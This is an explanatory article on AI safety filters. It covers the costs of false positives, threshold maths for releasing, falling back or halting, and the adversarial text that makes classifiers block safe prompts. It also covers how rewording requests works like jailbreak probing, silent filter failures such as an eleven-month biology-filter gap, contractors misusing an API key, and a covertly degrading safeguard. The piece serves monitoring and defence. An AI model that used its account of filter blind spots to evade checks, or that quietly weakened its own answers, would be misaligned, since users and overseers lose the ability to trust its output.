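In August, however, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own testing after it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional researchers may have noticed little difference. Anthropic offers vetted life scientists a separate access program with looser safeguards.

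Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives with the September 2026 model, but later describes this as 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Part of the reduction came from letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules restricted. A policy change can help users as much as a better classifier, but it doesn't mean the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

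Anthropic first planned to handle requests about building advanced AI models by lowering the quality of its answers without telling the user, according to Understanding AI. None of the measures above would have captured this. After strong criticism, the company agreed within days to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Visible false positives are annoying, but users can report them and operators can count them.

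### Charging for a refusal

False positives can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for responses that a filter stops partway through, and for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything. It charges for these early refusals when they concern biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not when they concern cybersecurity or general harms.

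Anthropic says it charges because doing so makes large-scale attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and because it had measured few false positives in the charged categories as of September 2026. The low number of false positives may surprise a toxicologist, but it is consistent with the policy, since Anthropic intends to block most professional toxicology.

The charge for a refusal depends on the length of the input. At Fable 5's launch price of \$10 per million input tokens, an attacker who sends 100,000 short prompts of 1,000 tokens each pays \$1,000 if the filter refuses them all in a charged category. A researcher who submits a set of papers totaling 100,000 tokens pays \$1 for one such refusal. If the application then falls back to another model, the researcher also pays for that model's answer, minus the fallback credit.

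The charge probably does little to deter a determined attacker, because \$1,000 is small compared with what a working attack could be worth. It may do more to discourage people who run automated attacks out of curiosity. A company that charges for refusals also has less financial reason to reduce false positives, so it is sensible to limit the charge to categories with few errors. Customers can't check those error rates unless Anthropic publishes them.

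### The cheapest response at each level of risk

To choose a threshold, an operator can apply the cost comparison for a filter outage to a single response. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is harmful, and let $C$ be the cost of releasing a harmful answer, measured in lost good answers. Releasing then costs $pC$ on average and halting costs $1-p$, so releasing is cheaper when

$$pC < 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{1}{1+C}$$

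With $C = 1{,}000$, the system should release the answer if the probability of harm is below about 0.1% and halt above that.

The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. In papers from 1957 and 1970, he showed when such a machine should decline to name a character and leave it to a person, which is known as the reject option. If a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should decline when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. In Chow's rule, declining costs the same whatever the character was, which would give a threshold of 1 in 1,000 here. The threshold for a filter is 1 in 1,001 because halting a harmful answer costs nothing.

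An output filter can also fall back to a weaker model. Suppose the fallback removes a share $r$ of the harm and costs a legitimate user a share $k$ of a good answer's value. Its expected cost is $(1-r)pC + k(1-p)$. Comparing this with the other two options gives two thresholds, which are simplest to write in terms of the odds $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{release below } \frac{k}{rC}, \qquad \text{halt above } \frac{1-k}{(1-r)C}$$

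If the fallback removes 90% of the harm and loses 20% of a good answer's value, the system should release the original answer when the probability of harm is below about 0.02%, use the fallback between that and about 0.8%, and halt above that. The table shows the expected loss for each option at four probabilities.

| Probability of harm | Release | Fall back | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
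| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 | release |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | fall back |
| 0.3% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | fall back |
| 2% | 20.00 | 2.20 | 0.98 | halt |

A fallback model is best for borderline cases. In the earlier example with 1,095 flags, the average flagged response had an 8.7% chance of being harmful. Sending all of them to the weaker fallback model would be as bad as losing 9,700 good answers, mostly because of the harm that remained. Halting them all would lose 1,000 good answers. Halting the clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to the fallback model would be better still.

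Fallback can be the best option only if $r > k$, meaning it removes a larger share of the harm than of the value.

### Turning a score into a probability

These thresholds apply to real probabilities, but a classifier's score may not be one. Developers often train classifiers on datasets in which about half of the examples are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means that nine in ten training examples with that score were harmful. The share would be far lower in ordinary traffic.

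The operator can correct for this by converting the score to odds and multiplying by the odds of harm in its own traffic. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If 100 responses per million are harmful, the odds in ordinary traffic are about 1 to 10,000. The product is 9 to 10,000, or a harm probability of about 0.09%. Under the worked example's costs, falling back has the lowest expected cost even at a score of 0.9.

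For this traffic, the two thresholds correspond to scores of about 0.69 and 0.988. The system releases the answer if the score is below the first threshold, falls back if it is between the two, and halts if it is above the second. If harmful responses become ten times as common, the same score means about ten times the risk, and the operator has to lower both thresholds.

The correction assumes that the scores matched real probabilities on the training data and that harmful text in live traffic resembles the harmful training examples. Attackers try to break the second assumption by writing prompts that get low scores. An operator should therefore check the scores against reviewed samples of its own traffic, including some low-scoring responses.

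### When the harm estimate is uncertain

The harm cost $C$ is usually the least certain number in the calculation. The next table shows how the thresholds change with $C$ for the same fallback model.

| Harm cost | Release below | Halt above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good answers | 0.22% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.022% | 0.79% |
| 10,000 | 0.0022% | 0.08% |

If the harm estimate is off by a factor of ten, the thresholds will be off by roughly a factor of ten. Different kinds of content therefore need different thresholds. If an insult is only five times as bad as a lost answer, and the filter can only release or halt, it makes sense to release a possible insult unless the probability that it is one exceeds about 17%.

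If the harm could have several sizes, the operator should use the average rather than the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that $C$ is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The average is 1,090, so the thresholds are close to those in the worked example. An operator that used the most likely value, 100, would release answers with a 0.1% chance of harm. Releasing each of these answers would cause an average loss of 1.09, compared with about 0.31 for falling back.

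The range in which the fallback model is the best choice also depends on how much harm it removes, which is uncertain. If it removes only half of the harm instead of 90%, the range shrinks to between about 0.04% and 0.16%. If it removes less than 20%, the range disappears, and the operator must choose between release and halt.

Operators have to give a catastrophe a finite weight, though some may object to trading it against any number of lost answers. No classifier can bring the probability of harm to zero, so a system that treated the harm as infinitely bad would have to block everything. A company that offers the model at all has implicitly chosen a finite weight, and writing the number down lets others challenge it.

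A better argument for being stricter than the average suggests, at least for a while, is that an operator can loosen a filter later but can't take back a dangerous answer. If it expects to learn more soon, it can start with a strict filter and loosen it then. Anthropic took this approach with biology, arguing that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

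This argument holds only if the operator loosens the filter as it learns. Data from the strict period also lacks what the model would have written for requests blocked before any output. The operator can recover some of this missing data by letting the model finish a sample of flagged responses without releasing them, then having people review them.

### Blocks that outsiders cause

An outsider can also cause false positives on purpose to deny someone else an answer. In 2024, Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao showed that adding short, harmless-looking text to users' safe prompts can make a safety classifier reject nearly all of them.

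Such an attack requires getting text in front of the filter, which many applications make possible by giving the model web pages, emails and shared documents to read. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a block. It describes this as happening in ordinary use and doesn't report any attacks.

If a company uses an agent to sort customer complaints, and one email can make the filter halt the whole batch, any customer can stop the company from seeing everyone else's complaints. The false positive rate that the operator measured on ordinary traffic doesn't measure this risk, because the attacker chooses the input. The company would also pay for the refusals in the categories where they are charged.

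Applications can limit the damage by processing outside documents separately, so that a flag affects only one of them. If the filter flags an email, the system can set it aside, finish the rest and tell the user which one it left out. It shouldn't discard flagged text silently, because a dishonest seller could then hide a bad review by adding text that triggers the filter. The operator should also record the source of each flagged passage, since a sudden rise in flags from one website points to a different problem from a rise across all users.

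A stricter threshold makes these attacks easier because less text is needed to cross it. This is another drawback of a large safety margin, and testing on ordinary conversations won't reveal it.

### Stops that people learn to override

Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to real ones. One example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that operators had grown used to frequent malfunction messages. The messages were cryptic and usually had nothing to do with patient safety. After many of these faults, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key.

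In a 1985 accident in Ontario, the machine paused and indicated that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and repeated this after each pause until the machine suspended the treatment. The patient had received a severe overdose. Software errors and missing hardware protections caused the accidents, not the operators' habits. But the operators had learned from earlier false alarms to ignore the pauses, which were the only sign that could have made them stop.

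The operators' habit was reasonable given their experience, and people who review a filter's flags could reasonably form the same habit. In the earlier example, a reviewer who approves every flagged response without reading it is right 91% of the time. At that rate, asking reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to work for long. The operator has to improve the precision of the flags reviewers see, for example by sending them only the highest-scoring responses and using fallback for the rest.

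Blocked answers also change how users behave. Anthropic's help page suggests that editing a message before retrying often helps. This is good advice for someone the filter has wrongly blocked, but people who follow it learn to reword a request until it passes, which is also how attackers look for a jailbreak. If thousands of legitimate biologists do this every day, the operator can no longer treat repeated rewording as a warning sign. Developers whose agents keep stopping may switch to a service without a filter.

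How easy it is to override a filter should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A filter can reasonably let users dismiss a warning about strong language with one click. For the most severe categories, users shouldn't be able to override the filter, and appeals should go to someone who sees the whole exchange.

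## Detecting filter failures that go unnoticed

A user whose harmless question is blocked notices immediately and may complain, but someone who asks for attack instructions and receives them has no reason to report the mistake. An operator that relies mainly on user reports therefore hears a lot about false positives and very little about false negatives, and can go months without knowing that its filter has stopped working.

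### What complaints leave out

Complaints about Claude Fable 5's false positives began within hours of its launch. ilSoftware.it (2026) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A user who got a forbidden answer from the same model would have had good reason not to report it.

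Formal reporting channels have the same bias. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises developers to log blocked requests, look for patterns in the false positives and report wrong blocks to support. Ban appeals are also one-sided. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number appealed. These figures leave out accounts that Anthropic should have banned but didn't, because their owners had nothing to appeal.

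An operator that tunes its filter to reduce complaints will tend to make it too lax. The earlier filter misses 5 harmful responses in a million and wrongly blocks about 1,000 acceptable ones. If one in 50 wrongly blocked users complains, the operator receives 20 complaints. If it then loosens the threshold so that false positives halve but misses rise to 15, complaints fall to 10 and the change looks like a success. But if a harmful answer again counts as 1,000 lost good ones, the 10 extra misses are as bad as losing 10,000 good answers, while the change saved only 500.

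Some false negatives do draw complaints. A user who receives an unprovoked insult may report it, and security researchers publish jailbreaks. A bug bounty, which pays people to report ways past a safeguard, partly corrects the bias. But bounty hunters usually test the public product, so they are unlikely to notice that an internal tool lacks a filter.

The operator can also require a test on harmful content whenever it loosens the filter. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions, it checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. A version that generally triggers may still miss more harmful content than the old one did, so an operator should run both versions on the same examples and compare how many each misses.

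### Four kinds of silent failure

A working filter will misjudge some texts. A silent failure is more serious because it can affect every response until someone notices. There are four main kinds:

- The filter did not run, and the system released the text anyway.
- The filter ran on only some routes. A route is any path from the model to a recipient, such as a public chatbot, an agent or an internal tool.
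- The filter intervened without notice, so the recipient took a changed or shortened answer for an ordinary one.
- The filter's rewrites hid a fault in the model, so users kept getting acceptable text while the drafts behind it got worse.

A fail-open service such as Microsoft's can produce unchecked answers during an outage, and a program will accept them unless it checks for the error. Routes that the filter doesn't cover are harder to notice, because the filter works wherever the operator tests it. *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a possible example. Klymok attached a filter to a model, set it to block content of medium severity and tried to trigger every category through an agent, but the agent answered normally each time.

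A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that the filter worked when someone tried the model directly, but that the agent route "may not be enforcing the filtering layer as expected". The moderator added that other users had reported similar experiences and the product team was investigating. This is a user's report with a tentative diagnosis, so it doesn't establish that the agent route lacked a filter or how many customers were affected.

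Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, described streamed answers that a filter may have cut off without notice. With an asynchronous filter and the developer's own data source, the answers broke off early but carried the finish reason "stop", which normally marks a complete answer. The answers were complete when Eley switched to the default streaming mode. A volunteer moderator suggested some checks but didn't identify the cause. If the filter was responsible, a program that waits for a normal stop reason, as is usually advised, would have accepted the fragments as finished answers.

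### Eleven months without a biology filter

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

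A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Flagged traffic was neither recorded nor sent to a reviewer, so a dashboard based on the filter's logs could not have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even a malicious person with only basic technical training.

Anthropic could investigate because it still had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely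 that the gap increased real-world risk.

The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. By Anthropic's own account, a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person as a red-teamer before April 2026. That person's transcripts would have looked like part of an exercise. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, finding nothing in them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 34 bad transcripts among the 378. Reading them all would have taken little work and removed this doubt.

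In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sensible, because a process that missed one route for eleven months may have missed others.

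An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could access without the biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access path had already been open for several weeks, so faster detection would have reduced the exposure far more than a faster response.

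### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The contractor gap was an accident, but Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard designed to go unnoticed. Anthropic has since removed the original description of the safeguard from the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces it.

The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialized chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, whereas the service visibly falls back to another model for cybersecurity and biology. The system card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations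 to shift its behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, which the service can then apply to selected requests.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. They may well send more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but the 0.03% figure is still a poor guide to what an affected research group would have experienced.

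The original text, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". Someone who asked for the best way to distribute a training run across 1,000 chips and got a deliberately mediocre plan could reasonably have disputed that.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains the reason for the restriction. The company worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, but was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect developers who ignore the terms.

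Protests began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behavior. Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for the refusal.

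*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

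### Did hiding the safeguard make sense?

The reason Anthropic gave is sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees every block can find the filter's boundary by rewording a request until it gets through. A visible filter therefore needs a larger safety margin, which causes more false positives. If attackers can't see the boundary, the operator can set it closer to the dangerous material.

But secrecy is weak protection against an organization with money. Suppose a hidden safeguard lowers the success rate on some programming tasks from 80% to 60%. Someone who runs about 80 tasks worded to trigger it and another 80 worded to avoid it has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford this, and it could have learned what to look for from the system card. A student who asks one question can't run such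 a test, so the secrecy would have worked best on the people Anthropic had least reason to worry about.

Critics also feared that hidden changes would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or using it for AI research in the public interest, Understanding AI reported. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards for high-risk subjects, scored 88%. Anthropic could also report that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8, which suggests that the safeguards account for much of the difference. If the safeguards had secretly weakened the answers instead, an outside researcher would have taken the lower score as the model's true ability.

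The damage to trust could have spread well beyond the affected 0.03%. According to Understanding AI, Lambert considered any model "categorically misaligned" if it became less capable without telling him. Anyone who got a disappointing answer about machine learning would have had to wonder whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. Outsiders would also have struggled to check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, since users can't report an intervention they can't see.

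Hidden interventions can also make faults harder to diagnose. According to the system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, accompanied by signs of distress. An engineer who saw such a failure without knowing about the safeguard would probably have looked for a bug in the model. Anthropic noticed the failures during development and reports that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

 

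The critics were right about the secrecy, which would have harmed honest users and probably would not have stopped a serious competitor. Making the fallback visible fixes the secrecy but does not resolve two other objections. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, and that this increases the imbalance of power. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of restriction entirely.

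### Unannounced switches in ChatGPT

OpenAI had faced a similar protest in September 2025, when ChatGPT began switching models mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation involved sensitive or emotional topics, the system might pass a message to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle it with more care. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

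OpenAI had earlier announced this kind of routing for moments of "acute distress". The Decoder reported that Turley's statement extended it to sensitive or emotional conversations in general, and that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Paying subscribers complained that they had chosen one model and received another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the routing off and that it wasn't clear when a switch happened.

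The routing was easier to defend than Fable 5's original safeguard because it was meant to give users a better answer, and they could find out about it by asking. But people ask only if they already suspect a switch. Because the routing worked message by message, a neutral question such as "Which model are you?" might go back to the default model, which would then give its own name.

Labeling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it would solve this. The label would not have to say "safety model", which OpenAI might reasonably worry would make a distressed person feel judged.

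### When rewriting hides a worse model

Suppose an update raises the share of harmful drafts from 0.1% to 2%, and the filter successfully rewrites 95% of them. The number of harmful answers that reach users rises from 50 to 1,000 per million. Few users will notice this serious increase, because 999,000 answers in a million are still acceptable, and the operator won't realize how much more it now depends on the filter. If the filter then fails open, users will receive 20,000 harmful answers per million, whereas the same failure before the update would have let through 1,000.

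Fable 5's system card describes a related case, although it involved a system prompt instead of a filter. Anthropic found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions its chatbot receives, and said it was working on the problem in training. Anthropic disclosed the fault, so this was not a silent failure. But a test run only on claude.ai could miss the weaker responses, because developers' applications don't automatically include that prompt.

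To detect such a fault, the operator has to evaluate the drafts as well as the finished answers. Whenever the filter changes a draft, the operator should save the original text, the final text, the model version and the filter version. A rise in flagged drafts after an update suggests a problem in the model, even if the released text looks fine.

These records contain some of the most sensitive text in the system, so few people should have access to them and the operator should delete them on a schedule. The setting that turns off blocking should never also turn off logging.

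Developers who use an outside filter may not be able to recover the drafts later. Microsoft, for example, doesn't store prompts or answers for content filtering. A developer who needs the drafts can use Microsoft's annotation mode and block them in the application.

### Checking every route and every response

A detection procedure needs five parts:

1. Send known test inputs through every route.
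2. Require a "checked" marker from the filter on each response before releasing it.
3. Count halts, refusals, rewrites and fallbacks separately for each route.
4. Log the original text whenever the filter changes or withholds it.
5. Have people audit a sample of the text that the filter released.

The test inputs should include a harmless phrase that the filter is meant to always flag, which shows whether the filter is connected. They should also include realistic harmful examples, because a classifier can still recognize the fixed phrase after losing the ability to recognize anything else. Finally, they need other harmless examples that the filter must allow, since a filter that blocked everything would pass the other tests.

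An operator can test an output filter by asking the model to repeat a prepared text, or by inserting the text at the point where the model's answer enters the filter. Inserting it is more repeatable but skips the steps before the filter, so it is worth doing both. The tests should use ordinary accounts, because an internal account may carry an exemption like the one that disabled Anthropic's classifiers, and the test would then not show what customers receive.

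The list of routes should come from traffic records, such as every credential that has called the model in the past month, because a list drawn from design documents will omit any route the designers forgot. The list should separate streaming from complete responses, and include agents, subagents, batch jobs, fallback models and contractors' tools.

The marker is evidence that the filter checked a particular response. It should contain the filter's version and a short code computed from the text, so that a program can't attach an old marker to a new answer. The filter itself has to create the marker, because surrounding software could otherwise add one to a response after the filter had timed out. When a response is streamed, each marker should also state which characters it covers.

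The operator can then compare the number of responses the model produced with the number of markers. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, this comparison would have shown millions of responses and no checks. A separate component has to count the responses, because otherwise one bad setting can erase both numbers.

Counting halts and fallbacks separately lets an operator detect changes that don't affect the total. If a fault turns 500 fallbacks a day into 500 halts, the number of interventions stays the same, but 500 users lose their answers. To detect a problem like the one Eley reported, the operator can monitor the length of answers marked "stop" and the share of them that end mid-sentence.

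A count of zero deserves an alarm, but how soon depends on traffic. If a route normally produces $\mu$ flags in a period and flags are independent, the chance of seeing none while the filter works is

$$P(0) = e^{-\mu}$$

At a flag rate of 0.05%, a route with 20,000 responses a day produces 10 flags on average. The chance of a day with no flags is about 1 in 22,000, so someone should investigate if one occurs. A route with 2,000 responses a day averages one flag and has none on 37% of days. Its operator would need a week without flags to have strong evidence of a failure, so small routes depend more on test inputs.

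### How often to test

Reliability engineers have a simple estimate for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. If failures occur at rate $\lambda$ and a test every $T$ reveals them, the share of time without protection is about

$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

We divide by two because a failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval before the next test finds it. With two silent failures a year and monthly tests, each failure lasts about 15 days on average, or about 30 unprotected days a year. With hourly tests, each lasts about half an hour, or about one hour a year.

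The service with 10 million requests a day would release about 3,000 harmful answers a year during these failures if it tested monthly, and about four if it tested hourly. This assumes that a working filter would stop one harmful answer per 100,000 requests. Sending 10 test inputs an hour through each of 20 routes takes 4,800 requests a day, or less than 0.05% of the traffic.

The estimate assumes that the tests detect every failure and that repairs are immediate. If each repair takes eight hours, two failures a year leave about 17 unprotected hours with hourly tests, and testing every minute would barely reduce that. Failures that the tests miss add much more unprotected time. The last column of the table assumes that the tests miss one failure in ten and that each missed failure lasts eleven months, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms did.

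| Test interval | Unprotected time a year, all failures testable | Unprotected time a year, one in ten missed |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 30 days | 93 days |
| Week | 7 days | 72 days |
| Day | 1 day | 67 days |
| Hour | 1 hour | 66 days |

Once tests run daily, finding a forgotten route is therefore worth far more than testing the known ones every hour.

A fault can also affect only some of the requests on a route. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, by snowan, summarizes Anthropic's account of a fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak on August 31. This fault was in serving the model, but a filter missing from a few servers would also affect only some requests.

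If each test request had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, the operator would need 373 requests for a 95% chance of reaching one. At 16%, 18 would be enough. In Anthropic's case, sticky routing kept sending affected users to the wrong servers. A test account that was always routed to a healthy server would miss such a fault no matter how many requests it sent, so tests should come from many accounts and, where possible, address each group of servers directly.

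### Auditing the text that got through

Test inputs show how the filter handles examples that the operator thought of. To find other misses, people have to read real responses that the filter released. If reviewers read $n$ randomly chosen responses and find no harmful ones, the highest harmful share $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

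Finding no harmful responses in an audit of 3,000 released responses bounds the harmful share of released responses at about 0.1%. It does not bound the share of harmful responses that the filter misses, which can be much higher when harm is rare. If only 100 responses per million are harmful before filtering, then even with the filter switched off, only 0.01% of released responses would be harmful, and an audit of 3,000 would find none of them 74% of the time.

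To show by random sampling that the miss rate is no more than 5 per million, reviewers would have to read 600,000 responses without finding a miss. Choosing most of the sample with a second classifier is more practical. Suppose the 1,000 responses it scores highest in every million contain 80% of the misses. Reviewers who read those 1,000 would find about four misses if the filter was working normally, and about 80 if it was off. Anthropic's review of the contractor transcripts used a similar method, in which a model read everything and people read part of what it flagged.

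The second classifier should differ from the filter in its training data or design, or it will miss the same texts. A small random sample is still needed to catch harm that both miss. Reviewers also miss some harmful text. If they recognize only 80% of it, finding none in a sample of 3,000 texts gives an upper bound of about 0.125% on the harmful share. The operator can measure how much reviewers catch by mixing known harmful examples into the sample.

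Even a good test is useless if nobody reads its alarms. Every few months, the operator should switch off the filter on a test route without telling the people on duty, and measure how long they take to respond.

When a test finds a real gap, the operator should repair the filter and run it over everything the route released since the last successful test. With hourly tests, that is about an hour of traffic. If nobody has ever tested the route, the operator has to recheck everything since the day it opened. The operator should also tell the developers whose applications received unchecked text, because they may have stored it or passed it on.
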